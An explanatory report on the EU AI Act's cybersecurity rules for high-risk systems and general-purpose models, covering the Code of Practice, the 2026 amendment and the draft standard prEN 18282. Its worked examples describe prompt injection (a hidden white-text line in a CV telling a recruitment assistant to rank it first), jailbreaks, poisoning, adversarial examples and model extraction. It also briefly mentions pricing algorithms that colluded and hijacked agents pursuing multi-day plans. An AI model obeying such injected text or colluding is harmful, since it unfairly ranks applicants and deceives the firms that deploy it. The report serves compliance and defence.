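# Cybersecurity obligations in the EU AI Act and the general-purpose AI Code of Practice

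## Which EU rules cover the security of AI?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (AI). It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Much of it has little to do with security, such as its bans on some uses of AI and its requirements that companies document their products and, in certain cases, tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Two provisions require companies to protect AI against attackers. Article 15 covers high-risk AI systems, which include software for sorting job applications or scoring borrowers, and Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind that chatbots and coding assistants run on. The two duties apply to different companies from different dates, and different documents fill in the technical detail. The legislators did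 not explicitly settle whether these duties amount to one security obligation or several.

### Two kinds of attack

A trained AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, stored in files on the developer's servers. In weight theft, an attacker copies those files, for example by using an engineer's login to reach a server. The developer still has its model, and its customers may notice nothing. But nobody can recall the copy, and the attacker can run it on other hardware without the developer's filters and monitoring, or retrain it until it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

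An attacker can also target a finished product without touching the model's weights. For example, a recruitment firm might use an AI assistant to read CVs and rank the candidates. An applicant could add a line in white type on a white background, instructing the assistant to rank this CV first. A person wouldn't see the line, but the assistant reads the firm's instructions and the CV as one stream of text, and it may obey the hidden line. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and they call it indirect when the instructions arrive in a document or web page that the system reads. Prompt injection is one type of application-layer attack, which reaches a deployed system through its inputs, data sources, tools or interfaces. Jailbreaks, in which users word their requests to get around a model's safety measures, are another.

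Defences against the theft of model weights have little in common with defences against hidden instructions. Access controls, encryption and staff vetting make weights harder to copy, but they do not stop the CV, which arrived through the channel the firm opened for applicants. The firm can limit the damage from a hidden instruction by restricting what the assistant may do without human approval, though this does not make its supplier's servers any safer. The two problems overlap somewhat, because an attacker who sends a system enough questions can sometimes reconstruct parts of the model from the answers. The draft European standard for Article 15 classes this as a confidentiality attack.

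### Models, systems and the companies responsible for them

The law treats the stolen model as an AI model and the deceived recruitment assistant as an AI system. A model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. To make an AI system, a company has to add other software to the model, at least an interface through which people can reach it. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, describes an AI system broadly as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The recruitment system consists of the model, the store of CVs, the screen on which the recruiter reads the ranking and any filter that checks text on its way in or out. The same model may also be part of a legal research tool, a customer service line and hundreds of other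 products.

According to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and models by their capabilities. Chapter III sets the rules for high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV sorting, exam scoring, credit scoring and remote biometric identification as examples of high-risk uses. The second covers AI that is a product regulated by one of the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment, as some medical devices do. Article 15 requires all high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity, including resilience against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change how the system behaves. Article 15 doesn't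 cover an ordinary writing assistant with no high-risk use, even if it is easy to manipulate.

Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models. Their providers must generally document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Only providers of models with systemic risk have a cybersecurity duty under Article 55. Among other things, they must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, regardless of what customers use the model for. Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, systemic risk comes from high-impact capabilities whose effects can spread at scale across the value chain. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission can designate further models, taking into account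 evaluation results, the number of users or a model's access to tools.

Recital 97 excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model those that a developer uses solely for research, development and prototyping before placing them on the market. Chapter V therefore does not yet appear to cover a laboratory's unreleased prototype, although the prototype might be a more attractive target for theft than any model already on sale. The obligations apply once the model reaches the market. Companies that sign the Code of Practice go further by committing to security measures throughout the model's life cycle.

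Both duties fall on the provider. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, a provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and then markets it, or starts using the system, under its own name or brand, whether or not anyone pays for it. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system and uses it under its own name is therefore a provider. The rules apply wherever a company is based, so an American or Chinese developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market has the same obligations as a French one.

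If a software house builds a CV-ranking product on a large laboratory's model and sells the product to an employer, the software house is the provider of a high-risk system and must comply with Article 15. The laboratory is the provider of the model and must comply with Article 55 if the model poses systemic risk. The employer is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, and its main duty is to follow the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the laboratory to give the software house documentation that lets it understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet its own obligations.

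### How the duties acquire technical detail

Neither article specifies security measures in enough technical detail to implement them. Words such as "appropriate" and "adequate" deliberately leave the choice of measures open, because EU product law generally sets the required result and leaves the technical means to other documents. The AI Act provides for two kinds of such document, harmonised standards under Article 40 and codes of practice under Article 56.

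To create a harmonised standard, the Commission asks the European standards bodies, in this case CEN and CENELEC, to have their expert committees write one. Once the Commission cites the finished standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, a provider that complies with it has a presumption of conformity. This means authorities must assume that the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. The presumption applies only to those requirements. Providers don't have to follow the standard, but those that don't must justify their own measures.

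The standards for high-risk systems are badly late. The Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, and CEN and CENELEC missed both that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. According to a European Parliament Research briefing revised on 21 October 2026, one standard, on quality management systems, came out that month and the rest were still in development. The cybersecurity standard for Article 15 is still a draft, dated May 2026, so following it gives no presumption of conformity.

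As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models. Instead, it points providers to the Code of Practice of 10 July 2025, which has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The chapter on safety and security, which contains the measures against theft of model weights, is relevant only to what the Commission calls the small number of providers of the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that a provider may demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods.

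The Code has less legal force than a harmonised standard would. Article 53(4) allows providers to rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published, and Article 55 does the same for models with systemic risk. Under both articles, only standards give a presumption of conformity. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show alternative adequate means of compliance for the Commission to assess. The Code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

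The legislators took the same view when they amended the Act in July 2026. Recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes "limited legal effect" to codes of practice and confirms that they grant no presumption of conformity. The amendment therefore removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, a formal legal measure. Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, taking utmost account of the European Artificial Intelligence Board's opinion, and publishes its assessment.

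How much this matters in practice is debatable. The Commission presents the Code as a compliance tool comparable to harmonised standards. It formally approved the Code on 1 August 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's *General-purpose AI Obligations Under the EU AI Act Kick in* (2025), and it supervises the companies that sign. It would therefore find it awkward to pursue a signatory that had fully followed the Code. But that signatory would have no presumption of conformity to rely on if the Commission, or later a court, still found its security inadequate.

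Providers of high-risk systems can also satisfy the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements, broadly hardware and software on the EU market. If a high-risk system falls within that law and meets the conditions in its Article 12(1), the new Article 42(3) of the AI Act deems the system to comply with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The accompanying recital describes the rule more narrowly, as applying only in so far as the manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity covers those requirements. The rule was already in the Cyber Resilience Act, and the legislators repeated it in the AI Act to make it more visible.

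### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

The duties for models came first and have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to request information, demand access to models and order recalls. Providers that placed a general-purpose model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*. The 2026 amendment did not change that date.

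Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, including Article 15. These rules were due to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I products a year later. They now apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The legislators justified the delay by pointing out that the standards and many of the national authorities were not ready. Parliament approved the change on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council followed on 29 June, and the regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III rules would have begun to apply.

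The amendment also took machinery out of the Annex I group by moving it to a different part of that annex, so Article 15 no longer applies to it directly. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For products still in the group, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where sectoral law already gives equivalent protection and may therefore replace particular requirements, including Article 15.

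The rules are more lenient for older high-risk systems than for older models. A system that was on the market before its start date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to recital 39, one lawful sale also exempts later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. A supplier could therefore keep selling a CV-ranking tool first sold in November 2027 for years without having to meet Article 15. Systems for use by public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

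For now, the AI Act's cybersecurity obligations apply unevenly. A company that poorly protects the weights of a newly released systemic-risk model already risks action by the Commission, but the maker of a recruitment assistant that follows instructions hidden in a CV cannot breach Article 15 until December 2027 at the earliest.

| Duty | Addressee | Object protected | Detailing document | Date |
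|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15: cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems | Provider of the system | The AI system, including its use, outputs and performance | Harmonised standard, still a draft (May 2026) | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
| Article 55(1)(d): cybersecurity of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk | Provider of the model | The model, including its weights, and its physical infrastructure | Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | In application since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026; 2 August 2027 for models on the market before 2 August 2025 |

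## What does Article 15 require of high-risk systems?

Article 15(1) requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems that achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Article 15(2) and (3) cover measuring and declaring performance, Article 15(4) covers robustness and Article 15(5) covers cybersecurity. The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties without changing their wording, as shown in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), which splits the Act's high-risk articles into single requirements, counts eight in Article 15 and finds that they address the broadest range of AI-specific risk sources.

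### Accuracy and the duty to declare it

Article 15 sets no minimum score. According to recital 74, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. An error rate that is tolerable in software that suggests exam marks to a teacher may therefore be too high in a device that looks for tumours. The provider chooses the level of accuracy and, under Article 15(3), must declare that level and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to give the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested and validated the system, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect them.

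The accuracy metric is easy to choose for some systems. A lender can compare a credit-scoring model's predictions with the loans that later went bad. Other tasks have no agreed right answer. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent, a system that pursues goals with little supervision, which allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, equity and local policy. Because no single allocation is clearly correct, an accuracy percentage would be of little use to the housing office. CV ranking has some of the same difficulty, since the employer never learns how the rejected applicants would have performed.

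Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify a related gap in Article 15, which requires accuracy but does not clarify its role in measuring robustness and cybersecurity. Engineers often measure both by how far accuracy falls under bad conditions. Suppose a system classifies 95% of ordinary test cases correctly, but only 60% of cases that an attacker has manipulated. The 95% figure clearly belongs in the instructions for use. The 60% figure seems to belong there too, because Article 13 requires the instructions to state the system's level of cybersecurity, but neither article prescribes a way to measure that level. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but does not name cybersecurity.

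The Act also does not define "consistently" or "lifecycle". According to Gardhouse and colleagues, people in practice assess consistency by tracking how accuracy or robustness scores vary over time, so any flaws in those scores also affect the assessment of consistency.

### Robustness: errors, faults and feedback loops

Article 15(4) requires a high-risk system to be "as resilient as possible" regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment, in particular those that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. These problems can occur without an attacker. In an example from Nolte and colleagues, a hospital upgrades to a new X-ray machine, and the new images differ in format or presentation from those its AI model was trained on. The model may then misread them, even though the patients are the same.

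Providers must take technical and organisational measures against such failures. The Act suggests redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. Gardhouse and colleagues interpret this as backup systems that take over when a component fails, safeguards that withhold an output when the system's confidence is too low, and mechanisms that shut the system down under predefined error conditions.

Providers of systems that continue to learn after release must also eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose a CV-ranking tool keeps retraining on the people its user hires. If it initially underrates graduates of one university, the employer hires fewer of them, the new training data contain fewer successful examples, and the tool ranks later graduates even lower. The provider has to counter this feedback loop, perhaps by adding data on applicants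 whom recruiters chose without seeing the ranking.

Critics find the robustness rules too vague and, for newer systems, too narrow. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) traces the vagueness to the Act's horizontal design, one law for all kinds of AI, and concludes that the Act needs detailed complementary standards. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that, for systems that change after deployment, the Act concentrates almost entirely on biased feedback and largely misses agents whose objectives shift or that pursue a goal by unintended means. They see some room for broader coverage in the rules' reference to interaction with other systems. Pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, for example, colluded to raise margins. Petrol pricing isn't a high-risk use, but the same wording could oblige the provider of a high-risk agent to prepare for its interactions with other agents.

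### Cybersecurity and the listed attacks

Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. For vulnerabilities specific to AI, they must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The Act briefly explains the first three terms but does not define the last two.

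Data poisoning is an attempt to manipulate the training data set. For example, a fraud ring might take out a few hundred small loans under names listed with the same fictitious employer and repay them promptly, so that the lender's next scoring model learns to rate applicants who list that employer as low-risk.

Model poisoning targets pre-trained components used in training. A software company that builds its CV ranker on a free model from the internet could download one that somebody has altered to favour every CV containing a rare phrase. The ranker would behave normally in testing, because the testers would have no reason to try the phrase.

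Adversarial examples, also called model evasion, are inputs designed to make the model make a mistake. Changes to an image's pixels, often too small for a person to notice, can significantly change a model's output. For example, a manipulated scan could lead a diagnostic device to wrongly report that a lung is healthy.

A confidentiality attack extracts information that the system should not disclose. For example, an attacker may work out whether a particular patient's record was in a medical system's training data by questioning the system repeatedly and comparing how confident its answers are. An attacker can also reconstruct part of a model from its answers.

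The term "model flaws" is unclear, as Nolte and colleagues point out. The other entries in the list are attacks, while a flaw is a property of the model. The term might mean any weakness in the model that an outsider can exploit, such as a credit-scoring model that gives a top score when the applicant leaves the income field blank. If it also covered defects that don't involve an attacker, it would duplicate Article 15(4).

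Prompt injection is not on the list. The hidden line in the CV is arguably an input designed to cause a mistake, although in one sense the assistant is just following an instruction. The attack doesn't have to fit a listed category, because the list is not exhaustive and the general duty covers any attempt to alter a system's outputs by exploiting a vulnerability. Whether the applicant is an "unauthorised third party" is less clear. The recruitment firm invited applicants to upload CVs, so this one had permission to submit a CV but not to give the assistant instructions. Article 15(5) covers the trick if "unauthorised" refers to the alteration rather than to access, which seems the more sensible reading. A recruiter who jailbreaks the firm's own assistant fits the wording less well, because the firm's staff are hardly third parties.

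Gardhouse and colleagues see a further weakness in the list when it is applied to agents. Its entries describe tampering with data, models or inputs at particular points, but an attacker who hijacks an agent may instead have it carry out a plan over days, in steps that look harmless individually. The general duty would presumably still apply, but the list gives the provider little guidance on what to defend against.

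### Where robustness ends and cybersecurity begins

Nolte and colleagues distinguish Article 15's robustness requirement, which protects a system's performance against unintentional disruptions, from its cybersecurity requirement, which protects against intentional ones. A misread scan is a robustness failure if a new X-ray machine caused it and a cybersecurity failure if someone tampered with the pixels.

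Machine-learning researchers call resistance to manipulated inputs "adversarial robustness", so an engineer who runs a robustness test with adversarial examples is, in the Act's terms, testing cybersecurity. Legal scholars don't all follow the Act's division between robustness and cybersecurity either. When discussing Article 15, Gardhouse and colleagues use "robustness" to mean a system's ability to keep working as intended while people deliberately try to subvert its safeguards.

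The earlier Cybersecurity Act, Regulation (EU) 2019/881, which created a framework for certifying the security of digital products, defines cybersecurity as the activities necessary to protect network and information systems, their users and other affected persons from cyberthreats. A cyberthreat is any potential circumstance, event or action that could damage, disrupt or otherwise adversely affect them. This includes both deliberate acts, such as a burglary in a server room, and accidents, such as a burst pipe. Nolte and colleagues object that the AI Act "artificially splits" this concept by assigning unintentional causes to robustness.

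Article 42(2) of the AI Act treats systems certified under the Cybersecurity Act as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. According to Nolte and colleagues, this suggests that the Cybersecurity Act's broader definition also applies inside the AI Act, which would contradict the division between Article 15(4) and (5). Article 42(2) mentions only cybersecurity, so it is safer to assume that a certificate covering accidental failures does not also count towards robustness. The contradiction seems to matter little in practice, because a provider has to satisfy both paragraphs whatever the cause of a failure. The European Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), a legislative proposal of 20 January, would repeal and replace the 2019 law, so the definition may change.

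The wording that applies depends on the cause of a failure, and Nolte and colleagues identify two discrepancies. One is that systems must be "as resilient as possible" to faults but simply "resilient" to attacks. "As possible" could mean that providers must do everything technically feasible, which would make robustness the stricter duty. It could also mean that some faults are tolerated but no successful attacks are. An absolute duty to withstand attacks is unlikely, however, because Article 15(1) requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness and cybersecurity, and Article 15(5) ties security solutions to the circumstances and the risks. Such a duty would also keep many systems off the market, since no known defence stops every adversarial example or injected instruction.

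The other discrepancy is that Article 15(4) requires "technical and organisational measures", while Article 15(5) mentions only "technical solutions". On a strict reading of Article 15(5), a provider would not have to train its staff to recognise fraudulent emails or vet the contractors who label its data. Recital 76 calls more broadly for "suitable measures, such as security controls". Recitals are not strictly binding, but the Court of Justice of the European Union gives them considerable weight, so a provider would be unwise to rely on the narrower wording.

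Article 15 applies to whole systems, but most machine-learning research tests models alone. Nolte and colleagues therefore look at a system component by component. A CV-ranking product, for example, contains a model, software that converts files to text, a database and a display. The converter might drop the second column of a two-column CV, which is a robustness fault, or pass the model white text that the recruiter can't see, which an attacker could exploit. Testing the model alone would reveal neither problem.

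Article 15(5) does not define the "AI specific vulnerabilities" to which its list applies. Nolte and colleagues propose a replacement test, under which a vulnerability is specific to AI if it would disappear when the AI component was replaced by one without AI. If a simple keyword counter replaced the language model in the CV ranker, a hidden instruction to rank this CV first would no longer work, so that vulnerability is specific to AI. An applicant could still hide extra keywords in white type, and an intruder could still guess a weak administrator password, so those weaknesses are conventional.

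### Does Article 15 cover the theft of model weights?

Gardhouse and colleagues read Article 15 as governing what a system does when someone tries to interfere with it. An intruder who downloads the weights of a CV-ranking model, for example, has not altered its use, outputs or performance. On their reading, the duty to prevent such theft comes from Article 55.

Nolte and colleagues interpret the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15(5) as protecting the integrity, confidentiality and availability of AI systems, including against the theft of sensitive information such as model weights. This is hard to reconcile with their general conclusion that robustness and cybersecurity both require resilience against disruptions of performance, because stealing a copy of the weights does not disrupt the system's performance.

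Their reading still has good support in the text. Article 15(5) lists confidentiality attacks, which seldom alter a system's outputs. If the paragraph concerned only alteration, listing them would have almost no effect, and courts avoid interpretations that leave words without effect. Recital 76 describes cybersecurity as resilience against attempts to alter a system's use, behaviour or performance "or compromise their security properties", and confidentiality is a security property. The recital also says providers should take into account, as appropriate, "the underlying ICT infrastructure", meaning the servers and networks where weights are stored. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a study of CV screening with language models, includes that passage among the recitals relevant to Article 15. The non-binding summary on the European Commission's *Article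 15* page replaces "confidentiality attacks" with "confidentiality breaches", which more naturally includes a stolen file. The broad definition of cybersecurity in the Cybersecurity Act would also support this reading, if it applies.

Other passages support the reading of Gardhouse and colleagues. Recital 77, on compliance through the Cyber Resilience Act, describes the risks to assess as attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's use, behaviour or performance. It gives data poisoning and adversarial attacks as examples and does not mention theft. Recital 115, which explains Article 55, expressly mentions model theft, so the legislators could evidently name it when they meant to include it. Recital 37 of the 2026 amendment also supports their reading. It describes the high-risk requirements as complementing other product laws without duplicating them, and as addressing "specific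 risks inherent to AI systems", including vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties. A break-in at a data centre does not fit that description because the risk is not inherent to AI.

The replacement test suggests a middle position. Copying weights from a badly protected server exploits a conventional vulnerability, because an intruder could copy ordinary source code the same way. An attacker who reconstructs a model from its outputs exploits the way AI works, and "confidentiality attack" describes this well. Article 15(5) would then require a provider to limit what its system reveals through its own interfaces, whether training data or weights. Theft of weights from the server would come under Article 15 only through the general duty in Article 15(1) to achieve an appropriate level of cybersecurity. The draft European standard is compatible with this position, because it defines confidentiality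 attacks in terms of a system's observable outputs or interfaces.

This middle position fits the wording best, but where the weights are stored may matter as much. A manufacturer that ships a diagnostic model inside its device puts the weights in every hospital that buys one. A thief who copies them can search for adversarial examples unobserved, then use those examples against devices in service. The theft enables interference that Article 15(5) covers, so appropriate protection arguably includes guarding the weights. If a CV ranker instead calls a laboratory's model over the internet, the software house has no weights to guard.

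The high-risk rules are meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Leaked training data can expose the people whose records it contains, so preventing attacks on that data serves this purpose. Stealing the weights of a CV-ranking model mainly hurts the provider's business and harms applicants less directly. A court that considered the rules' purpose would probably find it easier to apply Article 15 to extracted personal data than to a copied model.

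### Guidance from the Commission

Article 96(1)(a) requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Article 15. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (May 2026) address only whether a system is high-risk, and leave guidelines on the requirements for later. A separate draft, described on the website of Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, concerns the reporting of serious incidents. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission should also publish guidelines for makers of Annex I products by 1 August 2027. These are to cover how to reduce the burden of complying with both the AI Act and sectoral law, so they may do little to clarify "model flaws" or the status of stolen weights.

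Some national authorities have issued guidance before the Commission, including Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, which has published guides on accuracy and robustness. According to Mondaq's *AESIA's specialised technical guides to support compliance*, the robustness guide calls cybersecurity a cornerstone, which is hard to reconcile with a strict division between robustness and cybersecurity. Commission guidelines would carry more weight across the EU, but they would not be binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Since Article 15 does not apply before December 2027, a ruling on stolen weights is probably years away.

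## What does the draft European standard ask a provider to do?

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity but gives no method for working out what is appropriate for a particular system. The harmonised standard is supposed to supply that method. So far it exists only as a draft European standard ("prEN") of May 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence: Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), numbered prEN 18282. According to its cover, the text may change without notice.

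The draft asks a provider to first describe its system and the parts that need protection, then look for vulnerabilities and threats, decide which risks matter, choose measures against them, test the measures and document the result. These steps cover only security problems that are specific to AI, so they don't address general ones such as physical access to servers.

### Who writes the standard, and at whose request

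CEN and CENELEC set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in 2021 to write European standards on AI. Its members come from industry, small firms, universities and campaign groups. It had 195 eligible participants at the time of a spring 2025 survey, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The committee's Working Group 5, whose secretariat is run by the Danish standards body, wrote the draft standard, prEN 18282. The group's task is to find ways to meet the cybersecurity standardisation needs specific to AI systems, according to iTeh Standards' *WG 5*, an entry in an online catalogue of standards.

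The committee works from formal requests by the Commission. The Commission issued M/593 in May 2023 and followed it in 2025 with M/613, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as an amendment.

### From the public enquiry to the Official Journal

Working Group 5 missed the extended deadline of August 2025. Under the timetable in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, the draft should have gone to public enquiry by 27 August 2025, but the enquiry opened on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late. In an enquiry, national standards bodies collect comments in their own countries and then vote on the draft.

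By then CEN and CENELEC had already tried to speed the work up. In mid-October 2025 their technical boards set the fourth quarter of 2026 as the target for the AI Act standards and had JTC 21 form a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts, which they didn't name. They also decided that a draft with a positive enquiry result could skip the formal vote that normally follows. A month later, at JTC 21's plenary in Copenhagen, the Commission was still pressing for the "long-overdue standards", according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

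The national bodies opened the enquiry on prEN 18282 on 15 May 2026. It closed on 14 July in Lithuania, according to the Lithuanian Standards Board's *prEN 18282* (2026), and a day later in Germany, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry from DIN, the German standards body. It is unclear what happened next, because DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence*, still listed only the May draft on 5 November 2026, without the number of comments or the result of the vote.

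The result determines how much of the May text will stay. If the national bodies approved the draft, CEN and CENELEC can publish it without a formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. Providers would then get a standard close to the May text, including any faults that commenters found. If the draft failed, the working group has to revise it, and the changes could be large.

An earlier draft from the same committee, the quality management standard prEN 18286, failed its enquiry, which closed at the end of January 2026 with 1,288 comments. According to ETUC, the draft fell short both on the number of national members in favour and on the population-weighted count. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the revised standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its entry into force to 14 October 2026. If prEN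 18282 also failed and took as long to revise, CEN and CENELEC would adopt it around the end of 2026 and it would take effect around the end of March 2027. The iTeh Standards catalogue lists a forecast publication date of 12 January 2027, but that forecast was made before the enquiry closed.

A provider gains a presumption of conformity only once the standard is cited in the Official Journal, not when it is published. The Commission first reviews whether the published standard accurately reflects the law, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A critical review could take up much of the time left before 2 December 2027, when Article 15 starts to apply to CV-screening tools. On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed new rules on standard-setting that would set clearer deadlines and clarify the use of "common specifications", a back-up for when standards are not ready, as reported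 in The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal still has to become law, so it may come too late for this standard.

Outsiders have trouble following this work because JTC 21's projects are subject to confidentiality rules and national bodies sell the drafts. DIN charges at least €149.80 for prEN 18282. The free sample contains the contents list, the introduction, the scope and many of the definitions, so anyone can see which steps the draft prescribes, but they must pay to read the detailed requirements. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, addressed the wider problem of transparency in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

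### Describing the system and judging its risks

The software company that builds a CV-ranking product on an AI lab's model would start with clause 5, which requires a documented cybersecurity framework that connects threats, vulnerabilities and measures. Clause 6 then covers the system's scope and operational context, the assets that matter for its security, and the conditions in which customers run it.

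The draft distinguishes a system's environment, the structural and long-term factors that influence its security, from its circumstances, the short-term conditions that enable or shape a risk. For the CV ranker, the environment would include the cloud service it runs on and the employer's applicant database. A circumstance might be a week in which a popular job advertisement brings in 5,000 applications, when recruiters are most likely to accept the ranking without reading the CVs.

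The provider must also identify its assets. Annex D covers AI-specific assets and is normative, meaning that a provider claiming to follow the standard must comply with it. Here the obvious candidates are the model, the past hiring decisions used as training data, the applicants' CVs and the system prompt, which contains hidden instructions for ranking people. A software house that only calls the laboratory's model over the internet still has its prompt and data to protect.

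Clauses 7 and 8 separate vulnerabilities from threats. One vulnerability of the CV ranker is that its model reads the firm's instructions and the applicant's text as one stream. An applicant who hides a command in white type is a threat that exploits it. Both clauses end with a subclause linking threats and vulnerabilities to each other and to measures, so a provider should be able to trace each measure back to the weakness it addresses. That would make it harder to submit a general list of security products as evidence of compliance. An explanatory annex gives examples of threats, vulnerabilities and measures.

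Under clause 9, the provider judges which risks are relevant. The draft defines a cybersecurity risk as a combination of how much loss or disruption an incident would cause and how likely it is. Hiding a line in a CV costs an applicant nothing and needs no technical skill, so it is likely to happen. Corrupting the training data with false hiring records is harder because the attacker needs access to an employer's account, but one success could distort every later ranking. A provider might reasonably spend money on addressing both risks, and clause 9.3 covers the risks it decides to accept.

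The definition does not fit high-risk AI well. The draft adapted it from the Cyber Resilience Act, and a note describes cybersecurity risk in terms of harm to "an organization". When a hidden instruction puts one candidate first, it harms the applicants who lost their place on the shortlist, while the software house and the employer may suffer no disruption. However, the introduction mentions harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, and clause 9.3 links the results to the risk controls for the whole system. A provider that considered only its own losses would therefore misread the draft, but the note makes that mistake easy to make.

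### Choosing measures against the listed attacks

Clause 10, the longest part of the draft, covers the data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws listed in Article 15(5). It divides the measures against each by the functions in the same paragraph (prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control), which produces a grid of 25 boxes. "Detect" means identifying an attack or attempted attack during training, deployment or operation. "Control" means limiting and containing the consequences of an attack over time so that the system can keep running at an acceptable level of risk.

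If the software house trains its own CV ranker, it could fill the grid with the example measures below, which may differ from those in the draft.

| Attack | Prevent | Detect | Respond | Resolve | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Accept hiring records only from verified employers | Look for clusters of near-identical CVs marked "hired" | Halt retraining | Delete the false records and retrain | Cap the influence of any one employer's records |
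| Model poisoning | Check that the pre-trained model comes from its stated publisher | Search for phrases that sharply change a ranking | Return to the previous version | Replace the altered model | Have recruiters review rejections |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Give the model only text that a reader can see | Compare rankings with and without suspicious passages | Send the CV to a recruiter | Retrain on similar CVs | Stop the ranking from deciding invitations on its own |
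| Confidentiality attacks | Show ranks instead of exact scores | Flag accounts that submit thousands of similar CVs | Suspend the account | Retrain without the exposed records | Limit the number of queries per account |
| Model flaws | Test blank and malformed CVs before release | Watch for sudden jumps in scores | Block the affected file type | Correct the model and retest it | Keep a simple keyword ranking as a fallback |

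The draft does not require every provider to take the same measures. Its scope repeats the Act's words "where appropriate", and its introduction allows a provider to use alternative measures where a technique is not reasonably attainable, if it justifies them in the technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible because some of the techniques are still immature, but it also means that two providers could protect similar products quite differently and both claim to follow the standard.

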